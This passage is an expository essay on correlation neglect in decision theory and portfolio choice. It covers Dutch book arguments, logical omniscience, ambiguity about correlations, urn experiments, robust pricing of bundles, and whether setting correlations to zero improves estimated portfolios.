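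| Person | Heads bet plus tails bet, valued separately | Both bets together | Sure 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Risk-averse, sees the correlation | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Neglects the correlation | 50 | 72.9 | 100 |
| Narrow bracketer | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Only the neglector and the narrow bracketer put different values on the two things that always pay the same.

Armendt also tries to defend the equality on the left. Someone might reject it because they mind a double loss more than twice as much as a single one. He argues that such a person should already have rejected the earlier assumption that a bet's price rises in proportion to its stake. This reply doesn't work against the person with square-root utility, who values an even-chance bet at a quarter of its stake whatever the stake is, but still values the pair at twice the sum of its parts. Armendt concedes that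 his reply doesn't cover packages worth more than their parts, but he thinks natural examples are harder to find. He mentions a buyer who would pay more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrow ones. But risk-averse people often value hedges this way, so his defence leaves out many cases.

Another reply is to measure the bets in utility. The bet on heads is then worth 5, the bet on tails 5 and the pair 10, so additivity holds. But a bet that pays a fixed amount of utility does not pay a fixed amount of money. Someone who already stands to win 100 on heads needs to win another 300 on heads to raise their utility from 10 to 20. No bookmaker sells such bets, and Vineberg points out that utilities are not objective commodities. Measuring bets in utility may save the argument about beliefs, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to add up money prices.

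### A different mistake from selling piece by piece

The neglector's own prices add up. If they sell the bets one at a time, they ask at least 31.43 for the first and 41.42 for the second, which sum to the 72.9 at which they value the pair. They lose 20 when they sell the pair for 80 because that total is too low.

The philosopher Rabinowicz, who has compared arguments of this kind, argues that a person competent in logic and mathematics can suffer a guaranteed loss only by settling choices one by one when they could settle them all together. The narrow bracketer does this, but the neglector considers both bets at once and still loses. By this reasoning, the neglector must be failing to work out the bets' combined payoff.

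### Whether the pair and the sure 100 are the same option

Ramsey thought it absurd for a choice to depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered". Armendt takes this to be the real point of the Dutch book argument. He calls the fault divided-mind inconsistency: giving the same thing two different values at the same time. The certain loss only illustrates the fault, so it doesn't matter whether any cunning trader exists. The charge holds only if the two things really are the same, which is disputable for packages.

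The neglector prefers a sure 100 to a sure 80, and a sure 80 to the pair of bets, which pays 100 in every state. If options that pay the same in every state count as the same option, the pair is a sure 100. The neglector then prefers 100 to 80 and 80 to 100, which is a cycle and violates Monotonicity. If differently described options count as different, the neglector has a complete and transitive ranking, with the sure 100 first, the sure 80 second and the pair last.

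A trader can buy the pair from the neglector for 80 and sell it back as a sure 100 for 99. The neglector has then lost 19 and holds the same payoff as before. The trader cannot repeat this, because the neglector would have to swap the sure 100 for the pair, which they like less. A money pump, which drains someone's money through a repeated cycle of trades, therefore stops after one round, but the neglector can lose again on every new pair they acquire.

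The philosopher John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) examines how finely people may divide their options. His character Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice might say that there is no cycle, because staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering and harmless when it is Rome. Staying at home would then count as two options, and he could rank all four consistently. But anyone with a cycle could escape it this way, so transitivity would no longer rule anything out. Broome's solution is to treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

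In *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*, Mamou defends moderate Humeanism, the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable, against Broome's criticism. Mamou argues that decision theorists take for granted a description of the problem that includes everything relevant to the person, so their theory cannot settle whether a particular description is legitimate.

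On either view, separating options by description does little to defend the neglector. Someone who wants only money has no reason to care whether 100 comes from a bet or in cash, so Broome would count the two as one outcome. Mamou's approach depends on what the person finds relevant, and neglectors do not care about the wording. They rank the pair below the sure 100 because they falsely believe the bets could both lose. Listing the pair as a separate option makes their ranking consistent but does not correct that belief.

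### People who miss what follows from what they know

The neglector might know enough to deduce that one of the bets must win. *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (Lipman, 1999) calls a person logically omniscient if they know every logical consequence of what they know. No real person is, but standard expected utility theory treats people as if they were. Leonard Savage, who gave the theory its best-known axioms, acknowledged in 1967 that they require people to act on all the logical implications of their knowledge. He suspected that relaxing this requirement would lead to paradox.

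Lipman gives the example of a choice between $100 and a box that contains nothing if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is 1, and $200 otherwise. If the digit is not 1, the standard theory treats the box as a sure $200, because it holds that amount in every logically possible state of the world. In that case, someone who takes the $100 must be allowing for a logically impossible state in which the digit is 1.

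Lipman models such people by adding these impossible states to the ones that could occur. He infers them from which logically equivalent pieces of information a person treats as equivalent when choosing. Ellis and Piccione's mismatched temperatures are impossible states of the same kind. Impossible states let a theorist describe how a confused person chooses, but they do not make the choice good.

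Lipman's conditions exclude some people who run out of time or effort. Suppose a person learns that one bet pays on heads and the other on tails, works out that exactly one will win, and stops there. If someone had told them at the start that exactly one bet would win, they would have worked out that the pair always pays 100. For Lipman's states to exist, a person who can get from the first fact to the second, and from the second to the third, must also get from the first to the third. This rules out some of the laboratory behaviour that looks most like correlation neglect, in which people recognise how assets are related but ignore this when they choose.

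In 1967, Ian Hacking proposed judging the rationality of a person's beliefs against what is possible as far as that person knows, instead of against what is logically possible. A bookmaker in a Dutch book argument may not use facts about the world that the bettor lacks. Hacking extends this rule to logical facts, so a certain loss counts against someone only if their own knowledge ruled out every outcome in which they would have come out ahead.

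### The best objection to the certain loss

Several of the usual objections do not apply to the version of the argument that Ramsey and Armendt defend. A bettor can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever trader, but neither fact shows that their valuations are consistent. Alan Hájek raises a subtler objection, the "Czech book". The person who is 40 per cent confident of heads and of tails would also buy both bets for 80 and gain 20 for certain, so the argument seems to support breaking the rules of probability as much as obeying them. Hájek answers that people should accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Someone who gives heads and tails 50 per cent each would then also take the gain, so only the loss is unique to people with incoherent beliefs.

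A more serious objection is that a person may be able to rule out a sure loss only by acting on a belief they have no evidence for. Take someone with square-root utility and no other wealth who owns Lipman's box. They cannot compute the digit, so they reasonably give each of the ten possible digits the same chance. The box is then worth $162 to them, and they sell it for $170. The box in fact holds $200, so they have lost $30 for certain, just as the neglector loses 20 on the coin bets. To rule out such a loss, they would have to refuse any price below $200, as if they were certain that the digit is not 1.

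Vineberg makes the same point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy about a person who knows that a statement is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but has no idea which. Being half confident in it exposes them to a sure loss. A wild guess would avoid that loss if it happened to be right, but it would be less reasonable. Exposure to a sure loss therefore proves that a valuation does not match what the option pays, but not that the person was irrational, because their rationality also depends on what they could have worked out.

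### Not knowing, not applying and refusing

People who neglect correlation differ in how much they could have worked out. If nobody has told them that both bets depend on the same coin, their mistake is ordinary ignorance of a fact. A trader who exploits it is using information they lack, which the rules of a Dutch book forbid. Someone who has read the terms of two temperature bets, one in Celsius and one in Fahrenheit, but cannot convert between the scales is in a similar position. This person falls short of Savage's standard, but Hacking would not count the loss against them.

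Other people know the relation but do not apply it. Many participants in the experiments seem to do this, such as the college applicants who had answered a question about how the shared score worked, and the readers of a table who said that the assets moved together. The case for calling people irrational is strongest for this group. Armendt's norm applies to them because they put two values on things they have the means to recognise as the same. They are also harder to excuse by Hacking's standard. If they know that exactly one bet will win, they know enough to rule out the outcome that makes them sell for 80.

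Even then, Armendt does not conclude that the person is crazy or blameworthy, because an inconsistency can be minor or arise in a complicated situation. Vineberg adds that a person with inconsistent opinions may still have managed them as well as their goals and limits allow. That defence is convincing when a better answer is worth five cents, as in some of Eyster and Weizsäcker's problems, but much weaker when someone is deciding how to invest their retirement savings.

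A few people may agree, when shown, that the pair pays 100 on heads and 100 on tails, and still accept 80 for it while refusing to trade 100 in cash for 80. Broome would call this irrational unless some real difference justified the preference. A moderate Humean would accept it from someone who truly dislikes holding bets. Either way, this is no longer correlation neglect, because the person knows what the pair pays. Lipman leaves such cases out of his theory, although he does not object to calling them framing effects.

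In the experiments on narrow bracketing, showing people the totals eliminated most, but not all, dominated choices. An experimenter can't tell from a sale at 80 which kind of neglector the seller is. To find out, the experimenter should first ask the seller how the bets are related, then show the seller the total for each side of the coin and offer the choice again.

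## Choosing when the correlation is unknown

Eyster and Weizsäcker told their students what every asset would pay in every state, so the students could work out how the assets moved together. Outside the laboratory, people often know roughly how likely each gamble is to pay but not how often the gambles pay together. A lender may have good records of how often single borrowers default but few records of crises in which many default at once. Independence is only one of many assumptions that fit these records, though assuming it is not obviously a mistake.

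### What the separate chances leave open

Suppose two bets each have a 0.7 chance of paying 100. Each has a 0.3 chance of losing, so the chance that at least one loses is at most 0.6, and the chance that both win is at least 0.4. Both cannot win more often than either wins alone, so the chance that both win is at most 0.7. If the bets are independent, it is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49.

For two bets that win with chances p and q, the general rule is

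max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ chance that both win ≤ min(p, q)

and every value in between is possible. Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. With n bets, the chance that all of them win is at most the smallest single chance, and at least the sum of the chances minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative. Ten bets that each win 90 per cent of the time could therefore all win together 90 per cent of the time or never. Under independence they would do so about 35 per cent of the time.

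The next table shows what the two bets at 0.7 are worth to the person with square-root utility and no other wealth.

| Relation between the bets | Both win | Exactly one wins | Neither wins | Value of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset each other as far as possible | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 135.9 |
| Independent | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 123.9 |
| Matched | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | 98.0 |

The pair pays 140 on average in every row. Someone who knows only the separate chances can narrow its value to between 98 and 136, but needs a further assumption to be more precise.

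### The case for assuming independence

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a probability distribution. It is the sum of −P log P over all the outcomes, where P is the chance of each. Among all joint distributions with given marginals, the independent one has the highest entropy. *Correlation Concern* uses this to defend independence as a benchmark, since the independent distribution assumes the least information that the person lacks.

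The proof for the two bets at 0.7 is short. If r is the chance that both win, the chance that neither wins is r − 0.4, and each bet wins alone with a chance of 0.7 − r. Entropy is highest where

r × (r − 0.4) = (0.7 − r)²

The r² terms cancel, which leaves r = 0.49. Any other value would mean that knowing the result of one bet helps predict the other, and the person has no evidence of that.

But the highest-entropy value of r is not the midpoint of its range. Someone who thought every value of r from 0.4 to 0.7 equally likely would act on the average, 0.55, because expected utility is linear in r. This person would value the pair at about 116, as if the bets had a correlation of 0.29. Two reasonable ways of representing ignorance about the correlation therefore lead to different valuations.

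A more damaging objection is that people are seldom this ignorant, because they can often foresee a common cause. Suppose each bet wins 90 per cent of the time in a good economy and 50 per cent of the time in a bad one, and the two economies are equally likely. Each bet still wins 70 per cent of the time. If nothing else connects the bets, the probability that both win is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.53. Anyone who knows these figures would get the same answer from the maximum-entropy principle, so the principle supports assuming independence only for people who know of no common cause.

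Buyers of subprime mortgage bonds, by contrast, had reason to expect a positive correlation. *Correlation Misperception* (Ellis and Piccione, 2019) quotes Michael Lewis, who wrote that the same broad economic forces drove all of these bonds. When a shared cause pushes two gambles in the same direction, they pay together more often than independent gambles would. Treating them as independent therefore predictably understates the risk of holding both, which is dangerous for a risk-averse holder.

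### Judging a package by its worst correlation

However, people cannot list every common cause in advance. *Ambiguous Correlation* (Epstein and Halevy, 2019) describes an investor who explains each share's return by a set of known factors plus a remainder. If she suspects that her list of factors is incomplete, she has no basis for treating the remainders as independent, or as related in any particular way. Past returns are only of limited help, because correlations are harder to estimate than the behaviour of a single asset. Economists call this kind of uncertainty, about the probabilities themselves, ambiguity.

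Andrew Ellis models a person in this position in *Correlation Concern*. The person is sure of each gamble's own chances but considers a whole set, Π, of joint distributions that fit them. The value of a package, or of a lottery p over packages, is

V(p) = the lowest expected utility of p under any distribution in Π

Someone who can't rule out any value of r for the two bets at 0.7 values the pair at 98, the bottom of the range, while someone who is sure that r lies between 0.45 and 0.55 values it at about 116.

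Ellis derives this rule from five axioms. Weak Order, Continuity, Weak Monotonicity and Simple Monotonicity have the same role as in Ellis and Piccione's theory. The fifth, Negative Uncorrelated Independence, weakens the Independence axiom:

- If p ≽ q, and q involves only single gambles, then αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r for any lottery r and any α above 0 and up to 1.

Here r is a lottery, as in the earlier axioms, not a probability. If a person finds a package just as good as a single gamble, the package must have some advantage that makes up for its unknown correlation. Suppose a coin toss then replaces whichever option the person chooses with some other package half of the time. Both alternatives now involve correlation, so the single gamble loses part of its appeal and the person has no reason to switch to it. Full Independence would also forbid switching to the package. Ellis proves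 that the five axioms hold if and only if the person follows the worst-case rule, and that adding full Independence reduces Π to a single distribution, which is Ellis and Piccione's case.

The model explains only part of the behaviour that motivates it. The worst-case rule explains why the cautious person with the temperature bets prefers a sure 100 to the pair, but not why they also prefer the single bet to the equivalent combination of holding one temperature bet and selling the other. A mistake about the scales could only make that combination look safer, so for a risk-averse person the worst case is the true one. The two options are equal in that case, so the rule predicts indifference.

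The rule does explain why someone might refuse both sides of a trade. Suppose a trader with square-root utility will have 400 in one state and 100 in another, equally likely, state. A familiar asset pays 1 in the poor state, and the trader values a small amount of it at 0.67 per unit. A foreign asset pays the same, but the trader does not know this and thinks its payoff could be anything from independent of the familiar asset's to a perfect match. When buying, the trader fears that the foreign asset is unrelated to the poor state and will pay at most 0.50. When selling, the trader fears that it pays exactly in the poor state and asks for at least 0.67. Between these prices the trader neither buys nor sells the foreign asset, even though buying it at 0.55 and selling the familiar one at 0.67 would earn a riskless 0.12. A trader with a single belief about the correlation, even a wrong one,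 would have no such gap, because they would buy below one price and sell above it.

Ellis suggests that this gap could help explain why investors hold mostly domestic shares and why many people own no shares at all. His 2020 slides on *Correlation Concern* apply the idea to mortgage securities, whose issuance fell from over $600 billion a year before 2007 to under $20 billion after 2008. In this interpretation, investors first overlooked the uncertainty about correlation and then became wary of it. The fall is weak evidence that correlation in particular made investors cautious, because they had also learned that many of the individual loans were bad.

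### A coin toss between mirror images

Caution of this kind conflicts with Independence. Suppose A and B are bets that each pay 100 with an even chance, and nobody knows how they are related. Now consider a second pair, made up of A and a bet that pays 100 whenever B loses. If A and B win and lose together, the second pair is a hedge. If exactly one of A and B always wins, the bets in the second pair win and lose together. A person who considers every correlation possible fears that the bets in either pair will win and lose together, and values each pair at 50.

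Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two pairs the person gets. If A and B both win with chance r, then A wins while B loses with chance 0.5 − r. The toss therefore pays a total of 200 with chance r/2 + (0.5 − r)/2 = 0.25, whatever r is. By the same reasoning, it pays 100 with chance 0.5 and nothing with chance 0.25. The independent pair has the same chances, so the toss is worth 72.9.

| Option | Value if A and B are matched | Value if A and B offset each other | Value to the cautious person |
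|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Mirror pair | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Coin toss between the pairs | 72.9 | 72.9 | 72.9 |

Independence would require the cautious person to be indifferent between the toss and either pair, but they strictly prefer the toss because it turns an unknown risk into a known one. Negative Uncorrelated Independence permits this, since neither option is a single gamble.

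The drawback of this preference is that the person would refuse to sell for 72 before the toss but accept 51 after it, despite learning nothing about A and B in between. Once the coin has landed, they hold one of the two pairs, which they value at 50. The example also gives an unexpected justification for assuming independence. A person who chooses at random which side of B to take can treat the two bets as independent, however A and B are correlated. But investors can rarely choose at random between holding an asset and selling it short.

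Ellis's slides describe an alternative that keeps Independence but drops the assumption that the person can rank all options. The person ranks one option above another only if it has the higher expected utility under every distribution in Π. They cannot rank A and B together against a sure 60, because the pair might be worth 50 or 100, but they do rank the coin toss above the sure 60. Refusing a trade then shows that the person has no ranking, not that they put a low value on the package.

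### Bets on two urns

In a 2017 working paper, Epstein and Halevy tested whether people dislike not knowing how two uncertain outcomes are related. Subjects knew only that each of two urns held two balls, each red or black. One ball was drawn from each urn, and subjects could bet on the colour of the ball from one urn, or on whether the two balls would be the same colour or different colours.

Suppose someone prefers betting on red from one urn to betting on "same", and prefers betting on black from that urn to betting on "different". No single set of probabilities can explain both choices. The chances of red and black add up to 1, and so do the chances of "same" and "different", so red cannot be likelier than "same" while black is likelier than "different". A person who is unsure how the urns are related might still make both choices, because that uncertainty affects only the bets that depend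 on both urns.

In the main design, subjects at the University of British Columbia chose between bets that paid $25 or $26. Choosing a $25 bet over a $26 bet showed a strict preference. Epstein and Halevy dropped 24 of the 153 subjects for inconsistent answers. A separate group of 77, of whom 74 gave usable answers, compared each bet with a list of guaranteed amounts.

| Pattern of choices | Direct choices (129 subjects) | Lists of sure sums (74 subjects) |
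|---|---|---|
| Strictly prefers one-urn bets | 25 | 25 |
| Strictly prefers two-urn bets | 10 | 18 |
| Weakly prefers one-urn bets | 30 | 5 |
| Weakly prefers two-urn bets | 15 | 1 |
| Shows no preference | 15 | 17 |
| Fits a belief that the urns are alike, or that they are opposite | 34 | 8 |

No single probability can explain the choices of people in the first two rows, who make up 27 per cent of subjects in the direct choices and 58 per cent in the lists. *Correlation Concern* reports that a majority of subjects were inconsistent with a probabilistic model, but in the direct choices this holds only if one also counts the weak preferences, which ordinary beliefs could explain. In the last row, about a quarter of the subjects who chose directly behaved as if they had a definite belief about how the urns were related, although the instructions gave them no reason for one.

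Avoiding an unknown correlation is also different from avoiding unknown odds in general. In the standard test of the latter, which Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961, people choose between betting on an urn with a known half-and-half mixture and one with an unknown mixture. Of the 129 subjects, 60 strictly preferred the known urn. Of these, only 12 strictly preferred the one-urn bets, and 8 strictly preferred the two-urn bets.

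Epstein and Halevy show that the 12 cannot be explained by an obvious model of ambiguity, in which a person thinks both urns have the same unknown share p of red balls. Under this model, balls drawn from the two urns match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half. Someone who believes this and dislikes ambiguity must like a bet on "same" at least as much as a known even chance, and so more than a bet on red from one urn. A person who prefers the one-urn bet must doubt that the urns are alike.

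Their preferred model therefore includes two hypotheses. Either the urns have the same composition, or one has as many red balls as the other has black. Under each hypothesis, an urn is equally likely to contain zero, one or two red balls. The chance of drawing red from one urn is a half under both hypotheses, but the chance of "same" is 5/6 if the urns are alike and 1/6 if they are opposite. The person may be more averse to uncertainty about the hypothesis than to uncertainty about the composition. If the hypotheses are equally likely and the person applies a square-root curve only to the uncertainty between them, "same" is worth as much as a known 44 per cent chance, and the bet on red is worth as much as a known 50 per cent chance. If the curve applies only to the composition, "same" is worth as much as a known 43 per cent chance, and the bet on red is worth as much as a known 32 per cent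 chance.

Worst-case reasoning does not explain all such behaviour. *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* tested a nationally representative sample of 708 Americans with bets on two balls drawn from a single urn. If the first ball is put back before the second draw, the colours match at least half the time whatever the mixture, and exactly half the time if the mixture is even. A bet on matching colours is therefore never worse with the unknown mixture, yet 55 per cent preferred the known odds. These people seem to avoid ambiguity itself rather than its worst possible outcome.

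None of these subjects received the sum of two gambles, since each bet paid a single prize. The experiments show that an unknown correlation affects many people's choices, but they do not measure how much it lowers the value of a package of bets.

### Why a cautious seller prices goods separately

Carroll (2017), in *Robustness and Separation in Multidimensional Screening*, considers a seller who knows the distribution of buyers' values for each good but not how the values for different goods are related. The seller judges each pricing scheme by its lowest possible average revenue. Carroll proves that, by this measure, no scheme does better than pricing each good separately, even if the seller can offer bundle discounts or sell chances of getting a good.

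Carroll discusses an example in which a buyer values each of two goods at 1 or 2 with equal chance. By selling the goods separately, the seller can earn 1 on average from each, or 2 in total, however the two values are related. A bundle priced at 3 sells unless the buyer values both goods at 1. If the values are independent, the bundle sells three quarters of the time and earns 2.25 on average. If they are always equal, it sells half the time and earns 1.50, and if they always differ, it sells every time and earns 3. A seller who assumes independence would therefore offer the bundle and risk earning a quarter less than from separate sales.

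Carroll's proof constructs a joint distribution under which no selling scheme earns more than pricing the goods separately. When the goods are identical, a distribution in which each buyer values both equally is enough. When the goods differ, pairing high values with high and low with low may not be. Suppose the first good is worth 1 or 2 with equal chance, and the second is worth 2, 3 or 4 with chances of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. Separate prices earn 3. If the values rise together as closely as possible, the seller can earn 3.33 by offering the first good for 1, the second for 3 and both for 5. The worst case for the seller is therefore a less regular relation between the values.

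Separate pricing is also best under some other criteria. Wang (2024), in *Semi-Separable Mechanisms in Multi-Item Robust Screening*, finds that it minimises regret, the shortfall from what the seller could have earned with full knowledge. But the advice depends on what the seller doesn't know. Deb and Roesler (2021), in *Multi-Dimensional Screening*, find that selling only the bundle is best when the seller is unsure how much the buyer has learned about the goods.

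The result does not carry over directly to a person who holds gambles. Separate prices make the seller's average revenue independent of the correlation. An investor who chooses two assets one at a time is still exposed to the correlation, because the risk of their total payoff depends on how the assets are related. Valuing them separately makes this exposure harder to see but does not remove it.

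For a risk-averse investor, the worst case is also always that the gambles rise and fall together as closely as possible. Even then, splitting money between two equally good bets is no worse than putting it all in one, so a cautious investor has no reason to avoid the mixture, but may still see no benefit in it. Suppose one bet pays 100 with a chance of 0.7, and the investor could swap half of it for half of a bet that pays 100 with a chance of 0.68. Under independence the mixture is worth 60.6, against 49 for the first bet alone. Under the worst correlation it is worth 48.2, so the fully cautious investor keeps everything in the first bet.

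### Telling caution from misperception

The clearest difference appears when someone values a pair, its mirror image, and a third pair they know to be independent, such as bets on two separate coins. The table gives the values for even-chance bets of 100.

| Person | A and B | Mirror pair | Pair known to be independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes independence | 72.9 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Believes that A and B are matched | 50 | 100 | 72.9 |
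| Considers every correlation possible | 50 | 50 | 72.9 |

If someone with one wrong belief ranks A and B below the known pair, they must rank the mirror pair above it, while the cautious person ranks both pairs below it. This holds for any risk-averse person, so the experimenter does not need to know the shape of their utility function. A single valuation is much less informative, because a low price for A and B fits both of the last two rows.

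Full caution can also look like narrow bracketing. A fully cautious person values the pair at 50, and so does a narrow bracketer, who values each bet at 25. The two valuations differ when the bets have different chances of paying. If one pays 100 with a chance of 0.5 and the other pays 100 with a chance of 0.7, a narrow bracketer with square-root utility values them at 25 + 49, or 74. A fully cautious person with the same utility values them at about 82, because even in the worst case the second bet sometimes pays when the first does not.

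The portfolio experiments that showed every state or every joint probability gave students all the information about the correlation, so ambiguity in the ordinary sense cannot explain their mistakes. Students might still have doubted their ability to read the tables, but caution due to that doubt would have led them to better portfolios. In Eyster and Weizsäcker's Choice 4, for example, students who feared the worst correlation would have put everything in asset H, which was the best portfolio. Instead, students put almost half of their money in the other asset on average.

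Caution can explain why someone sells a pair of bets with undisclosed terms for 60, even if the pair turns out to pay 100 for certain. It no longer explains the sale if they still accept 60 after reading that one coin decides both bets and that exactly one will win, because only one joint distribution fits that description.

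## When ignoring correlation gives better results

Someone who knows nothing about how two gambles are related can only guess or be cautious. Investors usually know more because they can estimate correlations from past returns, but those who use these estimates can end up worse off than those who ignore correlation. Ignoring it may also be reasonable when the stakes are too small for the mistake to matter, or when the right answer takes too long to work out.

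### Too many correlations to estimate

A portfolio of n assets has n(n − 1)/2 correlations: one for two assets, 300 for 25 and 124,750 for 500. A single correlation is fairly easy to estimate. With 60 observations and a true correlation of 0.6, the typical error is about 0.08. Errors do more harm when an investor puts many estimates into a formula for the best portfolio, because the formula assigns the most money to whatever looks most favourable, often because of estimation error.

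In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) measured how much estimation error matters. A 2006 draft, *1/N*, gives an example with two assets that both return 8 per cent a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20 per cent and a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio is an equal split. If an investor estimates the first asset's average return at 9 per cent, Markowitz's formula makes the two weights proportional to 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91. Scaled to add up to one, the weights are 635 per cent and −535 per cent, so the investor sells the second asset short to buy more of the first. This portfolio still returns 8 per cent on average, but its standard deviation is about 26 per cent. An investor who set the correlation to zero would make the weights proportional to 9 and 8, hold 53 and 47 per cent, and do almost as well as with an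 equal split.

DeMiguel and colleagues tested 14 models of portfolio choice on seven sets of monthly returns, including industry portfolios and international share indexes. They estimated each model from past returns and recorded how its portfolios did afterwards, measuring the Sharpe ratio (the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation), the certainty-equivalent return, and the amount of trading. None of the 14 models consistently beat splitting the money equally. With figures typical of American shares, Markowitz's formula would need more than 3,000 months of data to beat an equal split of 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months for 50. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the comparison in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*.

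This is weaker support for ignoring correlation than it seems. DeMiguel and colleagues calculate that errors in average returns hurt performance much more than errors in covariances, and the error in the two-asset example was in average returns. The model with the best Sharpe ratios ignored average returns but used every covariance to find the lowest-variance portfolio without short selling. It did not beat the equal split by a statistically significant margin in any of the seven datasets, but DeMiguel and colleagues say they use the equal split as a benchmark and do not recommend it.

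### Setting the correlations to zero

Kirby and Ostdiek (2012), in *It's All in the Timing*, argue that the 2009 result is largely due to a research design that focused on portfolios with high estimation risk and extreme turnover. They propose a method called volatility timing, which keeps the estimated variances and sets every correlation to zero. The share of asset i is then

(1/σᵢ²) / (1/σ₁² + … + 1/σₙ²)

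where σᵢ² is the variance of asset i. An investor who neglects correlation and wants the lowest variance chooses exactly these shares, so volatility timing is strict correlation neglect adopted as a policy.

Kirby and Ostdiek tested a rule that never sells short and changes its holdings only when the estimated variances change. They found that it beat an equal split across assets. But a rule can look good because of the datasets researchers test it on, so Li compares the equal split with 13 rules said to beat it, using many datasets instead of a few.

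### Keeping only the direction

Chen (2025), in *Is Correlation Neglect Bad for Portfolio Diversification?*, seeks a middle course between using correlations in full and ignoring them. Chen starts from Kendall's τ, which compares how two shares did on two days chosen at random. The shares agree if both did better on the same day, and disagree if each did better on a different day. τ is the chance of agreement minus the chance of disagreement, so it depends on the direction of movements and not on their size.

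In the main tests, Chen did not count agreements. For a family of distributions that includes the bell curve, τ follows from the ordinary correlation ρ:

τ = (2/π) × arcsin(ρ)

Chen applied this formula to the estimated correlations. It turns 0.2 into 0.13, 0.5 into 0.33 and 0.9 into 0.71. So in practice the rule shrinks each of the usual estimates by between a fifth and a little over a third. Its success is good evidence for shrinking correlations, but weaker evidence that direction carries the useful information.

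Chen used daily returns on American shares from 1995 to 2023. Every 21 trading days, Chen estimated variances and correlations from recent returns, formed the portfolio with the lowest estimated variance and held it for the next 21 days. This gave 287 periods between January 2000 and December 2023. The table shows the results for 500 large companies, with estimates from either 525 or 1,250 days of returns. Volatility is the yearly standard deviation in per cent. Turnover is the value of the trades at each rebalancing, as a multiple of the portfolio's value.

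| Rule | Volatility, 525 days | Sharpe ratio, 525 days | Turnover, 525 days | Volatility, 1,250 days | Sharpe ratio, 1,250 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 20.2 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 20.2 | 0.46 |
| Volatility timing (correlations set to zero) | 17.4 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 17.6 | 0.55 |
| Direction only (shrunk correlations) | 10.2 | 0.57 | 1.12 | 10.5 | 0.67 |
| Correlations as estimated | 36.0 | 0.17 | 36.11 | 11.7 | 0.44 |

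With 525 days of data, using the estimated correlations in full worked very badly. When there are barely more days than shares, some combinations of shares look almost riskless by chance, and the formula assigns them very large positions. The resulting portfolio had short positions worth 16 times its value. Shrinking the correlations made such combinations look riskier and reduced the short positions to about 1.5 times the portfolio's value.

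Chen concludes that using correlations fully and ignoring them fully are both suboptimal. The volatility data clearly support this, since the direction-only portfolio was much steadier than volatility timing, a highly significant difference. The evidence on Sharpe ratios is much weaker, because none of the gaps between the two rules is statistically significant, including the largest, which was 0.81 against 0.57 with 1,000 companies.

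Trading costs would narrow the gaps further, because the direction-only rule trades about twelve times as much as volatility timing. With 525 days of data, the direction-only rule had a certainty-equivalent return of 5.33 per cent a year, against 5.02 for volatility timing. If each trade cost 0.1 per cent of its value, trading would cost about 1.3 per cent a year under the direction-only rule and about 0.1 under volatility timing, which would put volatility timing ahead. With 1,250 days, the direction-only rule would keep some of its lead.

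Chen also ran simulations in which the true correlations were known. With 50 assets and 505 days of data, portfolios built from the estimated correlations had a volatility of 7.4 per cent, close to the lowest possible 7.0 per cent and better than the 8.1 per cent of the direction-only rule. With 500 assets and the same number of days, their volatility was 30 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent for the direction-only rule and a lowest possible 2.7 per cent. Ignoring part of the correlation therefore helps when there are many assets and only a short history of data.

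Looking only at whether two shares move in the same direction can also mislead. In version B of Ungeheuer and Weber's shares, the two usually move in opposite directions but crash together, and their correlation is 0.21. Counting agreements between years gives a τ of −0.22, which makes the second share look like a hedge. Chen's formula would give a τ of 0.13 instead, because it assumes a distribution that these shares do not have.

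### Nothing to estimate in the laboratory

Estimation error doesn't justify ignoring correlation in Eyster and Weizsäcker's experiment, where students had only two assets and a table that gave the payoffs in all four states. DeMiguel and colleagues find that optimised portfolios do better when there are few assets and plenty of data, and a complete table is more informative than any amount of data.

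The students may have ignored correlation out of a habit that serves them well elsewhere. If so, we would expect people to ignore a correlation that they have to estimate from a sample and use one that they can read exactly. Weber and colleagues found the opposite. Participants who drew 60 pairs of returns and saw them as bars adjusted their portfolios to the correlation, while those who read the exact probabilities did not. The rule that does well with real shares also relies heavily on variances, whereas Eyster and Weizsäcker's students played down the differences between them.

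An investor can sensibly set correlations to zero when dividing money among shares, but not when judging the risk of the resulting portfolio. If each of 500 shares has a volatility of 30 per cent, an investor who believes they are independent expects an equal split to have a volatility of 1.3 per cent. The equal split in Chen's data had a volatility of 20 per cent.

### When the stakes are small

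A common approximation for the value of a gamble is its mean minus (γ/2) times its variance, where γ measures how much the person dislikes risk. For two gambles held together, the value is

E(X) + E(Y) − (γ/2) × [Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2 Cov(X, Y)]

Someone who neglects correlation leaves out the last term in the bracket, so they overvalue the package by

γ × Cov(X, Y)

If the covariance is negative, people who ignore it undervalue the package by the same formula. Halving both gambles halves every deviation from the mean. The covariance is an average of products of two deviations, so it falls to a quarter of its size, and so does the error. The error also shrinks relative to the average payoff, which only halves.

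For someone with square-root utility and wealth w, γ is about 1/(2w), or 0.00005 when w is 10,000. The table shows how much this person overvalues two matched coin bets if they treat the bets as independent.

| Payoff of each bet | Error by the formula | Exact error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
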